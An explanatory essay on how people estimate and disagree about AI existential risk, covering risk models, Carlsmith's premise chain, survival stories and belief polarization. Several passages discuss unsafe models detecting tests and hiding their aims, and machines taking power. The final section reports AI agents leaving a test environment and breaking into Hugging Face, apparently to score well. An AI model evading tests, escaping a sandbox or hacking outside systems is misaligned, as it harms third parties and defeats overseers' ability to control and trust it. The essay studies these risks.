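Strong evidence survives selection better than weak evidence. Suppose each of the twenty items had a 20% chance of revealing something shocking if the risk were high, and a 1% chance if it were low. A shocking result from one item drawn at random would have a likelihood ratio of 20. Knowing only that an advocate could find at least one such result among the twenty still gives a ratio of about 5. A listener who suspects selection should therefore pay more attention to the best item on a list than to its length, and should ask how many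 items the advocate examined. Better still, the two sides could agree on which tests to count before anyone knows the results.

### Drawing the connections

Dozens of overlapping arguments are hard to keep track of, so several teams have tried to diagram them. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) used fault trees, which start from an unwanted event and work backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the first large-scale use of the method to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors. The 2016 model had no numbers, but its creators hoped it would help people discuss the risk and decide how to reduce it.

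A fault tree shows how a disaster could come about, but a Bayesian network is better for showing how arguments affect one another. In this kind of diagram, each claim is a node, and an arrow from one claim to another means that the first affects the probability of the second. Each node has a table that gives the claim's probability for every combination of true and false among the claims that point to it. A shared assumption appears once, with arrows to everything that depends on it, so the calculation doesn't count it more than once. The earlier example of S is a small Bayesian network.

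*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a much broader attempt, which built on a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The team read the literature, consulted experts and mapped the main points of dispute, from analogies with other kinds of intelligence to how people might lose control. The map includes the assumptions of both sides. It covers sudden jumps in capability as well as slower improvement, and allows for advanced intelligence that is spread across many systems and has no goals of its own.

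The map also shows that the two sides' main assumptions are connected. Whether an advanced AI has goals affects whether it would try to improve itself or design a successor, and that affects how abruptly capabilities grow. Someone who comes to doubt that machines will have lasting goals therefore has some reason to expect capabilities to grow gradually.

MTAIR made less progress on probabilities. Its software could accept them, but the team first had to get them from experts, and it found that experts didn't agree on the terms. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* explains that there is little point in asking when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive if respondents mean different things by it or reject the concept. So the researchers devised a preliminary exercise in which participants sorted cards with terms from the debate into groups and discussed their reasons.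 When the paper was written, the researchers had tried this only among themselves, and they admitted that the map might turn out to be more valuable than any estimates.

A thesis on a successor project, AMTAIR, lists further obstacles in its chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations*. It estimates that turning one argument into a formal model took 200 to 400 hours of expert work. The models went out of date as the debate moved on, and each represented only one worldview. The chapter also says that MTAIR collected probabilities through structured interviews with experts, which seems to conflict with the team's own account. AMTAIR uses language models to extract the claims and connections from a text and then add probabilities, with the aim of taking hours instead of weeks. Maps would then take less work to make, which might make it practical to compare several worldviews. The parties could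 still disagree about what the terms mean, and a model extracted from one person's essay will lack any connection that the writer overlooked.

The size of the network is another difficulty. A claim that depends on three yes-or-no questions needs eight probabilities, and a claim that depends on ten needs 1,024. Jackson and colleagues note that large networks are hard to compute and that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated figures for them. Modelers may leave out connections to keep the model manageable, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that published estimates of AI risk tend to neglect the dependencies between events. The AMTAIR thesis suggests treating the claims as independent at first, finding out where that changes the answer, and adding connections only there.

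A detailed model may not give a better answer than asking experts for the final figure. Krys, who builds such models, has defended the detail by noting that experts in his workshops preferred narrower questions. He accepts that the modeller must still combine their answers reliably, and nobody can yet check the results against actual catastrophes. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* raises a deeper problem. Experts on new technologies disagree about what causes what, as well as how likely it is. If so, their models need different causal links as well as different numbers, and averaging their estimates within one network would hide the disagreement. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 specialists, report that there is still no consensus on the best method, even for the narrower set of risks they considered, mostly AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons of mass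 destruction.

Two people who disagree can avoid most of these obstacles by drawing a smaller map together. Experience with the larger projects suggests the following order of work.

1. Agree on the outcome, the date and the main terms before discussing any probabilities.
2. Write down each argument, for either side, as something we observe or can work out, and ask how likely it would be if the risk were high and if it were low.
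3. For each argument, name whatever would make it irrelevant if it turned out to be false. Put arguments that share such an assumption into one group.
4. Give each shared assumption a probability once, and work out a joint ratio for its group, as in the calculation with S.
5. Multiply the ratios of groups that seem independent of each other, and draw an arrow between any that don't.
6. Ask how each argument got onto the list, and what someone looking for the opposite conclusion would have found in the same place.
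7. Change one assumption at a time and see which of them moves the result most.

Two people could agree on the strength of every argument and still reach very different probabilities because they had grouped the arguments differently. Suppose three of the five alarming findings depend on S and the other two are independent arguments with a ratio of 2 each. The three together have a ratio of about 1.8, so the total is about 7, which raises a prior of 5% to 27%. The same prior rose to 12% when all five depended on S and to 63% when none did.

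Even without numbers, a map can show which disagreements matter and which follow from them. When Truong and colleagues compared the investor Marc Andreessen with Yudkowsky, they found two independent disagreements behind the men's different conclusions: whether the arguments for existential risk make any testable claim, and whether those arguments contradict themselves. Andreessen also called it extraordinary to claim that AI could destroy humanity, while Yudkowsky thought it plausibly would, but the researchers treated that clash as a consequence of the second disagreement. Andreessen and Yudkowsky could have argued about what counts as extraordinary without either learning why the other believed what he did.

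## Multiplying premises to disaster, or ways to survive

Someone who, unlike Andreessen, thinks the case for existential risk makes sense still has to turn it into a probability. She can list everything that would have to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe and multiply the probabilities that each happens, or list everything that might prevent one and multiply the probabilities that each fails. The two methods should give the same answer, but the same person can easily get very different answers from them.

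### Six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists what would have to be true for AI systems to take power from humanity by 2070. The systems Carlsmith had in mind outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make plans and carry them out, and they understand what they could do with power over people. He called them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. His argument is a premise chain, meaning that every premise must hold for the conclusion to follow, so the probabilities multiply.

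| By 2070 | Probability if all the premises above hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building ones that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
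| This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the product to 5% and would add perhaps a percentage point or two for AI takeovers that don't fit all six premises. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilization.

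The two 40% figures lower the total most. Carlsmith expected engineers to have trouble controlling the goals of systems that they select only by their behaviour. But a system is safe enough if it behaves well in the situations it actually meets, and ordinary testing should reveal many problems. A system could hide its aims during testing only if it cared about what happened afterwards and could fool people who were looking for hidden aims. On the step from a trillion dollars of damage to a complete loss of power, he pointed out that a trillion dollars is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina. Frightening accidents can also lead to recalls, new laws and even worldwide bans.

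Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true. Carlsmith's 40% for machines permanently taking power from everyone applies to a world in which companies have built APS systems, safe ones are much harder to build, and some of the unsafe ones have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Asked today, without those conditions, many people would give a far lower figure. Multiplying probabilities that leave out the conditions gives a meaningless result. If each premise can come true only when the earlier ones have, the running products are the probabilities of each premise without those assumptions. Multiplying the six running products together gives about 1 in 38,000, because it counts the doubt about whether anyone can build an APS system six times.

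In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%, without saying which premises he had changed his mind about. Increases of at most ten points per premise would have been enough. For example, the total is 10.6% with 75% for feasibility, 85% for incentives, 50% for the difficulty of building safe systems, 70% for a trillion dollars of damage and 50% for the complete loss of power. His low and high figures for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

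He also had two general doubts. The picture seemed to him a very specific way for the future to go, and such specific visions are usually wrong. And he had discussed it mostly with friends and colleagues who already worried about AI. He tried to allow for both doubts in his figures, so discounting his 5% for the same reasons would count them twice.

Open Philanthropy, the funder where Carlsmith worked, asked other AI safety researchers to review the report and give their own probabilities. A team from the MTAIR project, in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, put these into a computer model and found a median total of 9.15%. The reviewers' answers varied widely. The team fitted a curve to them and estimated that about one expert in ten would give a total above 17%, and one in twenty above 27%. A few totals are missing because some reviewers were reluctant to accept how Carlsmith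 divided up the question.

### Does splitting a claim make it look unlikely?

Yudkowsky calls one mistake in such calculations the multiple-stage fallacy. You can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages and giving each a moderate probability. Three stages at 70% each give 34%, six give 12% and twelve give 1.4%, though the event is the same. Soares, his co-author, also criticised the method as biased when he reviewed Carlsmith's report.

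Carlsmith anticipated the objection and listed three ways a chain could mislead. People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the total. They may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier premises are true. A reader who hasn't pictured the world after a trillion dollars of damage might put the complete loss of power at 10% instead of 40%, and the total would fall to 1.3%. Finally, the conclusion can be true even when a premise is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive to do so. Carlsmith therefore regarded his estimate as a lower bound.

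He replied that refusing to divide the claim is risky too. Someone who estimates the chance of a takeover in one go may not notice how many things would have to go wrong. Some events do require many things to happen. A burglar who needs a key, the alarm code and an empty house is less likely to succeed than one who needs only an open window. Finding a bias in one method also doesn't show that another method is better.

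Carlsmith checked his estimate with a shorter chain of premises. He gave 65% to APS systems becoming feasible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to unsafe ones causing an existential catastrophe. The product was again about 5%. He then restated the argument as a list of reasons why we might be fine, and got about 95% that we would be. This is weak evidence that he avoided the fallacy, because he had deliberately made the figures consistent and, as he admitted, had got used to thinking in six premises. Randomly assigning people to the long or short version and comparing their totals would be more informative.

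Some people now cite the fallacy to dismiss any low estimate that comes from a chain. One forecaster, who was uneasy about claims that disaster is nearly certain, complained of social pressure to accept Soares's criticism as decisive. A low total may mean that the method is biased, but it may also mean that disaster requires many steps, and he thought both explanations deserved some weight. A reader can weigh them with the formula from Ord and colleagues. If a chain gives 5%, and she would say 30% if the method were biased, then a 50% chance of bias gives her an overall estimate of 17.5%. The MTAIR team's model similarly lets users decide how much weight to give Carlsmith's chain and broader arguments, such as the comparison with other species.

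A critic who thinks the total is far too low should also be able to say which premises deserve higher probabilities. Carlsmith's six probabilities would have to average about 96% for their product to reach 80%. Someone who believes the risk is 80% must either defend probabilities that high or describe other routes to disaster that make up the difference.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), ask instead how humanity could survive, partly to make sceptics explain why they expect things to go well. They describe four survival stories, each a way humanity avoids destruction by AI. In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard and AI never becomes powerful enough to threaten us. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In the alignment story, extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals give them no reason to destroy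 us. In the oversight story, some of these systems do aim to destroy us, but people reliably detect and disable them.

The three philosophers consider the next few thousand years. They define destruction as extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They don't count political rule by machines that leave people largely free in their personal lives.

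The long horizon makes every survival story harder to believe. Language models may be running short of human writing to learn from, but that might delay progress for decades rather than millennia. A serious accident could persuade governments to ban the research, much as nuclear accidents made it harder to build reactors, but no lesson of that kind has been tested over a thousand years. Alignment also has to withstand competition, because if a system turned out to be harmless because it cared only about mathematics, companies would build another one they could use.

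Oversight has to be close to perfect, because small risks accumulate. A steady risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 63% over a thousand years. Keeping the total under 5% for three thousand years would require an average yearly risk below about 1 in 58,000. An optimist can answer that AI will help to make AI safer, so the yearly risk will soon become tiny. Cappelen and colleagues still expect dangerous periods whenever a new capability appears before anyone has learned to control it. Nobody knows how many such periods there would be or how dangerous they would be.

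To turn the stories into a probability, the three philosophers compare them to coins that humanity tosses one after another. A single head saves us, and only four tails in a row destroy us. With T for technical plateau, C for cultural plateau, A for alignment and O for oversight, the chance of destruction is:

P(T fails) × P(C fails | T fails) × P(A fails | T and C fail) × P(O fails | T, C and A fail)

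They work this out for several imaginary people.

| Chance that the story succeeds if the ones above it fail | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
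| **Humanity is destroyed** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The totals are correct, but the original table's caption multiplies the chances of success instead of the chances of failure. A reader who followed it would get 66% for the strong optimist and 0.01% for the pessimist.

The preprint contains two other slips. Cappelen and colleagues put the risk of destruction between 24% and 81% for someone who gives each story a chance between 5% and 25%. The lower figure should be 0.75⁴, or about 32%; 24% is the result for four stories at 30%. They also wrote that the strong optimist rates the chance of survival 6,561 times higher than the pessimist does, but that factor applies to the chance of destruction. The optimist puts survival at 99.99% and the pessimist at 34%, which differ by a factor of less than three. In the journal version, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne still describe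 the 6,561 factor as a difference in the chance of survival.

The factor of 6,561 is 9⁴, because the pessimist thinks each of the four stories is nine times as likely to fail as the optimist does, and those ratios multiply. Smaller disagreements also compound. If one person gives every story a 40% chance of success and another gives every story 60%, they put the chance of destruction at 13% and 2.6%, a factor of five. Differences compound like this only when they all point in the same direction. Someone who is more hopeful than you about alignment and less hopeful about oversight may reach a similar overall estimate.

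Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%. Suppose someone gives the two plateaus together at most an 80% chance of saving us. She must then accept at least a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will emerge, so keeping the risk of destruction under 5% requires at least 75% confidence that alignment or oversight will work. A 50% chance for alignment and another 50% for oversight if alignment fails would be enough to reach 75%. Getting the risk down to 1% would take about 78% for each, and 0.1% would take about 93%. The argument therefore has little force against someone who puts the risk at 5%. It has much more against someone who puts it at one in a thousand, unless she is far more than 80% sure of a plateau.

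Carlsmith's chain and the survival stories use the same arithmetic, because the failure of alignment is a step towards disaster and its success is a way to survive. But the wording can change a person's estimate. A cautious person who gives each of the four survival stories a 30% chance puts the risk of destruction at 24%. If she met the same four questions as premises in an argument for disaster, and cautiously gave each premise 30%, she would put the risk at 0.8%. Her two sets of answers conflict, since the chance that alignment works and the chance that it fails must add up to 100%. She would at least see this if she answered the questions both ways.

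### Dependent layers and unlisted possibilities

The survival stories form what safety engineers call a Swiss cheese model, in which each layer of protection has holes and an accident happens only when every layer fails. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, compares the four stories with the defences against Covid. Washing your hands works whether or not the government has closed the border. Oversight of AI is different, because people will probably use AI to do much of the overseeing and can't rely on those systems if alignment has failed.

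Grossi applies this to the moderate optimist, who gives oversight a 50% chance after alignment has failed. If half of that chance came from methods that need aligned AI, only 25% is left, and the risk of destruction rises from 6.25% to 9.375%. Grossi calls this roughly a 33% increase, but it is a 50% increase. The extra 3.125 percentage points are a third of the new total. He then counts a ban on research as another, cruder method of oversight. With a ban and alignment both ruled out, only a third of the original 50% remains, and the risk of destruction rises to about 10.4%.

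The formula already uses the chance that oversight works given that alignment has failed, as Grossi accepts. Someone who thought about that condition before answering 50% has nothing to correct. His warning applies to people who answer 50% because they have no idea, but his own figures are no firmer. He gets 25% by dividing oversight into two kinds and 17% by dividing it into three, and dividing it into more kinds would give another figure. He acknowledges that this way of treating ignorance is controversial. Still, he is probably right that people who don't fully take in that the earlier defences have failed will tend to underestimate the risk. The same is true of people who don't fully imagine the earlier steps in Carlsmith's chain.

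One defence can also weaken another. Grossi imagines that an accident frightens governments into attempting a ban, and research loses funding. A powerful system arrives anyway, mostly by improving itself, and the methods for controlling it are out of date. But a failed ban might equally give safety researchers some extra years. Cappelen and colleagues worry that safety work could make a ban less likely. In their example, safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Since nothing terrible has happened, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system destroys humanity. If safety work raises the chance of successful oversight from 30% to 40% but lowers the chance of a ban from 20% to 5%, the chance that both fail rises slightly, from 56% to 57%.

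There may also be ways to survive that nobody has thought of. Cappelen and colleagues suggest adding a category for "other survival stories", which philosophers call a catch-all hypothesis. They leave the calculation to the reader, but Grossi doubts that anyone can do it. If the catch-all has a 50% chance of saving us, the moderate optimist's 6.25% falls to about 3.1%. If it contains four separate stories with a 50% chance each, the risk falls to 0.39%. We have no way of knowing how many stories are missing, because the uses of a technology are hard to foresee. Engineers first developed the steam engine, for example, mainly to pump water out of mines. Grossi concludes that we probably can't give the risk of destruction a number or even a range without assuming something about the catch-all.

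This seems too pessimistic. Even if we don't know how likely the catch-all is, we can work out how likely it would have to be to bring the risk down to 1%. Starting from 6.25%, a sceptic would have to believe there is an 84% chance that something nobody has thought of will save us after all four known defences have failed. Starting from the pessimist's 66%, she would have to put that chance above 98%. She would do better to argue that one of the known defences is stronger than it looks.

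Carlsmith deliberately excluded cases in which people use AI to do harm, so his 5% estimate does not include the risk from the kind of doomsday cult that worries Nielsen.

### Lower and upper bounds

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, proposes to make use of these gaps. Since an argument like Carlsmith's covers only some routes to disaster, the real risk should be at least as high as its product. Since a list of survival stories covers only some ways to survive, the risk should be no higher than the chance that they all fail. In symbols:

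P(all the premises hold) ≤ P(catastrophe) ≤ P(all the listed survival stories fail)

Dung's example of a missing survival story is a world with many extremely powerful AI systems, some or all of them hostile to human interests, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. He compares this with our own situation, in which no human has caused an existential catastrophe so far because nobody is powerful enough to do it alone, and large groups who wanted to would find it hard to coordinate. Cappelen and colleagues treat such a stalemate as an extreme case of oversight, and doubt that it would stay stable for thousands of years. Dung answers that the label doesn't matter, because someone who didn't have the stalemate in mind when estimating the chance of successful oversight will have overestimated the risk. He doesn't think a catch-all solves this problem, because nobody can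 estimate the probability of a story without some idea of what it might contain.

The inequality is guaranteed only when both bounds come from one person whose credences are consistent and refer to the same event and date. Combining Carlsmith's original 5% with the moderate optimist's 6.25% would put the risk in a suspiciously narrow range. With the strong optimist's figures, the upper bound is 0.01%, which is 1/500 of the lower bound. Dung rightly regards such a clash as a useful sign that at least one estimate is wrong, but it doesn't show which one.

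These estimates concern different events. If machines permanently took over the world's governments in 2060 but left people free in their personal lives, Carlsmith would very probably call it an existential catastrophe, while Cappelen and colleagues would call it survival. His estimate also stops at 2070, while theirs covers thousands of years.

Even when the definitions match, the bounds can be wrong because the probabilities used to calculate them are wrong. If the right figure for the complete loss of power is 10% rather than 40%, Carlsmith's chain comes to 1.3%, and the risk could be 3%, below his lower bound of 5%. If the right figure for alignment is 20% rather than 50%, the moderate optimist's upper bound should have been 10%. A person can also give a survival story too high a probability because she has forgotten a danger, such as the misuse of obedient machines. Omissions from the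 lists shift the estimates in a predictable direction, while mistaken probabilities can shift them either way and are likely to matter more. Carlsmith allowed a percentage point or two for takeovers outside his premises, while his low and high figures for the premises gave totals 39 points apart.

Dung hopes that estimates will become more precise as people consider more scenarios. He suggests adding up the probabilities of several disaster scenarios, each on the assumption that the previous ones don't happen. But each new scenario adds another uncertain number. If someone can't quite rule out ten disasters and gives each one 3%, the total is 26%. At 0.1% each, the total would be 1%. Reluctance to give probabilities near 0% or 100% can therefore make disaster look unlikely when the argument is a long chain of premises, and likely when it is a long list of disasters.

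The bounds are most useful to a single person checking her own views. Suppose her premises multiply to 5%, and she puts the chance that all her survival stories fail at 20%, using the same definition of catastrophe and the same date for both. The remaining 15% covers futures in which every defence she listed fails but the disaster she described doesn't happen. In some of them, rival machines may hold each other in check, and in others people may use AI to destroy themselves. Until she decides how likely each of these is, she can't tell whether her estimate of the risk should be closer to 5% or 20%.

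## Why the same evidence can move two people apart

Suppose two friends examine their views with equal care, and one settles on a 5% chance of catastrophe while the other, who is more sceptical, settles on 0.1%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise their estimates to about 17% and 0.4%. The gap between them would grow from about 5 percentage points to about 17, even though they agree on how strong the evidence is.

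This widening depends on the scale, because her odds are about 53 times his both before and after the evidence. More surprisingly, the same evidence can raise one person's estimate and lower the other's without either making a mistake, because background assumptions affect the likelihood ratio as well as the prior.

### Choosing a reference class

One way to choose a prior is to ask how often similar things have turned out badly. The past cases used to calculate that frequency are called a reference class. An insurer who has never met you can look up what share of drivers your age crashed last year. But you also belong to the class of people who drive your make of car, and that class may have a quite different crash rate.

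AI belongs to classes with very different histories. As a new technology, it joins thousands of others, some of which have killed a great many people but none of which has ended humanity. As something that may become more intelligent than we are, it joins a class with arguably one earlier member, modern humans, whose arrival went badly for several other species. The Neanderthals died out within a few thousand years of our reaching Europe, though researchers still argue about why.

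Under Laplace's rule of succession, these classes can give very different probabilities. The rule adds one imaginary case of each outcome to the record before calculating the frequency, so that a short record can't produce certainty. For a thousand technologies without an extinction, it gives a probability of 1/1,002, or about 0.1%, compared with 2/3, or about 67%, for a single arrival that ended badly. Moving someone from the first figure to the second would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2,000.

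Neither figure is very reliable. The record of technologies couldn't include one that ended humanity, because nobody would be alive to count it. The figure for intelligent species is based on a single case, so it depends mostly on the rule used to calculate it. Someone unsure which class fits can take a weighted average. If she puts 90% of the weight on technologies and 10% on intelligent species, her prior is about 6.8%, nearly all of it from the species class. A sceptic who wants to stay near 0.1% must therefore give the comparison with species almost no weight.

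LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about past cases in much this way. In the podcast interviews that Truong and colleagues analysed, LeCun said countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history, in a continuing game of cat and mouse. Yampolskiy said an existential risk leaves no second chance. He compared permanent control of a superintelligence to writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. Nobody has managed this even with simpler software. More examples of successful countermeasures are unlikely to persuade him, because in each one people survived the first failure.

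Bareis and colleagues object that much of the literature they reviewed treats AI as a competitor of humanity, and their objection applies to the comparison with species. They trace this habit to Turing's imitation game and to the later contests between people and machines that researchers used to measure progress. If they are right, AI resembles a rival species partly because we keep making it compete with people. A concerned reader can answer that the comparison only requires systems that are better than people at getting results in the world, whether or not they are rivals.

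No rule determines which reference class is correct, but people can ask why the cases in each class turned out as they did. If past technologies haven't caused a catastrophe because people could see the damage and repair it, the two sides can investigate whether people will be able to do the same with AI, even if they never settle what AI most resembles.

### One test record, two conclusions

Background assumptions affect the likelihood ratio through beliefs about how the evidence came about. The probability of the evidence E if a claim H is true is:

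P(E | H) = Σ P(E | H, A) × P(A | H)

Here A stands for each background possibility in turn, and Σ means we add up the results. The calculation with the shared assumption S was a simple case with two possibilities, that S is true and that S is false.

Suppose that an AI model passes all its safety tests. A safe model does this with probability 0.7, since even a safe model sometimes makes mistakes. An unsafe model does it with probability 0.95 if it can tell that it is being tested, and 0.2 if it can't. Two observers accept these figures, and both start with a 50% credence that the model is unsafe. They disagree only about how likely it is that an unsafe model could detect the tests, which one puts at 10% and the other at 90%.

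| | Detection 10% likely | Detection 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a spotless record if the model is unsafe | 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.275 | 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.875 |
| Chance of a spotless record if the model is safe | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Likelihood ratio for "unsafe" | 0.39 | 1.25 |
| Credence that it is unsafe after a spotless record | 28% | 56% |
| Credence that it is unsafe after any other record | 71% | 29% |

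Both observers reasoned correctly, even though the spotless record reassured one and slightly worried the other. The record's effect switches between reassurance and worry when the chance of detection reaches two thirds.

In the last row, the suspicious observer finds an imperfect record reassuring. She thinks an unsafe model would probably have noticed the tests and behaved perfectly, so a model that slips up is more likely to be safe. If she doesn't want to accept this, she should reconsider her figures.

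More argument about the record won't help these two agree, but research on whether an unsafe model could recognise the tests would. Both would end at 58% if they learned that it certainly could, and at 22% if they learned that it couldn't.

### What happens in experiments

Psychologists long regarded this kind of divergence as irrational, largely because of an experiment that Lord, Ross and Lepper reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). They chose 48 Stanford students, half strongly in favour of the death penalty and half strongly against it. Every student read about two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other that they don't. Each side thought the study it agreed with was better conducted and more convincing. After reading both, supporters said they were more in favour of the death penalty than before, and opponents said they were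 more against it.

Lord and colleagues objected that the students discounted evidence because of a belief and then used that evidence to strengthen the same belief. They did not object to the students' distrust of unwelcome findings, since anyone would be sceptical of a study that reported a herbal cure for cancer.

Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment with 118 people and got the same pattern, but they dispute what it shows. In the original, everyone read both studies, so there was no comparison group. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence people saw for each side, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. The 1979 students also estimated their own change in views, and according to Guess and Coppock, no repetition that measured opinions before and after has found polarization. Kuhn and Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996),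 concluded that mixed evidence does polarize people, but infrequently.

Even the original result need not be irrational. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) describes a supporter of the death penalty who is 80% sure that it deters crime but thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts agree. She also assumes that researchers tend to find what they expect. If the experts are right, each study has a 90% chance of reaching the true answer, and if they are wrong, bias reduces this to 50%. Two conflicting studies therefore suggest to her that the experts are wrong. Since she thinks most experts probably doubt that the death penalty deters crime, her confidence that it does rises to about 88%. An opponent with the opposite beliefs falls from 20% to about 12%.

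Jern and colleagues claim only that the experiment can't rule out this reasoning, not that the students used it. Their example also treats expert opinion as unrelated to the truth, which few people would accept about a field they trusted. But it has the same structure as the safety-test example, with expert opinion in place of the model's ability to detect the tests.

When two people agree about how the factors are connected and differ only in how likely they think the background factors are, whether the same evidence can move them apart depends on how those factors bear on the evidence. If the factors do so only by making the hypothesis more or less likely, both people must move in the same direction. For example, two doctors may disagree about whether a patient has flu because they disagree about whether she was exposed to it, but a high temperature will make both of them think flu is more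 likely.

Two people can move in opposite directions when a background factor affects the evidence in some other way. In an example from Jern and colleagues, two people glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that White is winning. One thinks Smith is playing White and the other thinks Jones is, so they draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player. When Jern and colleagues assigned the probabilities for such cases at random, between 5% and 12% of the trials produced this divergence.

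In an experiment testing whether people reason this way, 417 online participants worked on a medical puzzle with no political content. They saw how common four invented diseases were and judged which of two classes a patient's disease belonged to. They then saw two conflicting test results. In the condition that should have made people more confident, one result indicated a common disease in the likelier class and the other a rare disease in the other class, so the second was probably an error. Among participants who had to say which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more confident, compared with 22% in a control group. Among participants who were not asked this question, the most common response was to become less confident. The results support the theory only in part, because many participants did not reason as it predicts.

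In *Diverging Opinions*, Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) made people's opinions diverge using only coloured balls. Each urn had two compartments, one with mostly red or mostly green balls and the other with mostly black or mostly white. Participants bet on which of two groups an urn came from. Urns in the first group were mostly green and white or mostly red and black, while those in the second were mostly green and black or mostly red and white. Each participant privately saw one ball from the red and green compartment, which on its own didn't help identify the group. Everyone then watched the same 14 draws.

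When all 14 balls came from the black and white compartment, participants' disagreement tended to grow. Once it was clear that this compartment was mostly white, a person who had seen a green ball should have put the chance of the first group at 75%, and a person who had seen a red one at 25%. When the shared draws came from both compartments, participants disagreed less often.

In the last round, participants saw the totals of everyone's earlier bets and could have inferred from them what the others had seen in private, but a sizeable minority still disagreed. On average, people gave their own information more than twice the weight of the information from the five others in their group. Much of this overweighting came from the participants, about a fifth of the total, who had also made a basic error in the first round. Some of the remaining disagreement was therefore irrational, although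 the original disagreement was rational.

People who argue about AI often rely on private evidence. Suppose one engineer has spent thirty years watching unreliable prototypes become reliable products, while another has spent thirty years watching intruders get past every defence. After reading the same report on a new model, they may disagree more than they did before, and neither can easily share the experience behind their view with the other.

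Two people may also distrust each other's reports. In *Scientific Polarization* (2017), O'Connor and Weatherall simulated researchers who share all their results and have the same aims, but put less trust in results from people whose beliefs are far from their own. These researchers can split into lasting camps. O'Connor and Weatherall compare this with the dispute over whether Lyme disease persists after a short course of antibiotics, in which one side suspects quackery and the other suspects industry influence. They don't claim that discounting results this way is rational, but scientists do have to judge somehow who is reliable.

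### Telling sound divergence from bias

If different background assumptions can justify opposite conclusions, people can invent assumptions to excuse almost any reaction. One check is to ask someone, before the evidence arrives, how each possible result would change her view. Jern and colleagues describe a gambler who grows surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green. Someone who becomes more alarmed after a safety test, whatever the model does, makes the same mistake.

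It is a mistake because a consistent person's current credence must equal the average of the credences she might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. The suspicious observer of the safety tests meets this condition. She gives a 79% probability to a spotless record, which would raise her credence to 56%, and a 21% probability to any other record, which would lower it to 29%. The weighted average is 50%, her current credence.

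On the standard Bayesian theory, a person shouldn't be able to predict which way new evidence will move her beliefs, because if she can, she should already have allowed for it. Dorst points out in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that real people often can. Someone may know, for example, that a year among AI safety researchers would make her more worried and that a year among sceptical engineers would make her less so. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues that no background beliefs can excuse such predictable movement on the standard theory. He concludes that the theory is too strict and that predictable polarization can sometimes be rational, so being able to predict a shift in one's own views is not conclusive proof of bias.

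Another check is to imagine the opposite result. A sceptic who dismisses an alarming experiment because the set-up was artificial should also dismiss a reassuring one with the same set-up. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) combined many studies of political bias and found it about equally strong among American liberals and conservatives, with correlations of 0.235 and 0.255 respectively. Neither side should therefore assume that only the other is biased. Some of the measured bias may still be reasonable, since a surprising result deserves more scrutiny than an expected one. But someone who scrutinises a surprising result more closely should still count it, with less weight, because throwing it out entirely will make her too confident.

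People can also move apart without new evidence. In *Us vs Them*, Gennaioli, Schwerter and Tabellini (2026) reminded some of their 12,960 American participants of an economic or cultural conflict without giving them any news. Disagreement on a range of political issues grew by 8% to 35%. Differing views about how evidence came about can't explain this, because participants were shown none.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

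In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could attack computer systems, and the agents left the test environment, apparently to find a way of doing well in the test. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that normally restrict such behaviour. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI described its part in it on 21 July. Commentators mostly accept these facts but disagree about what they show.

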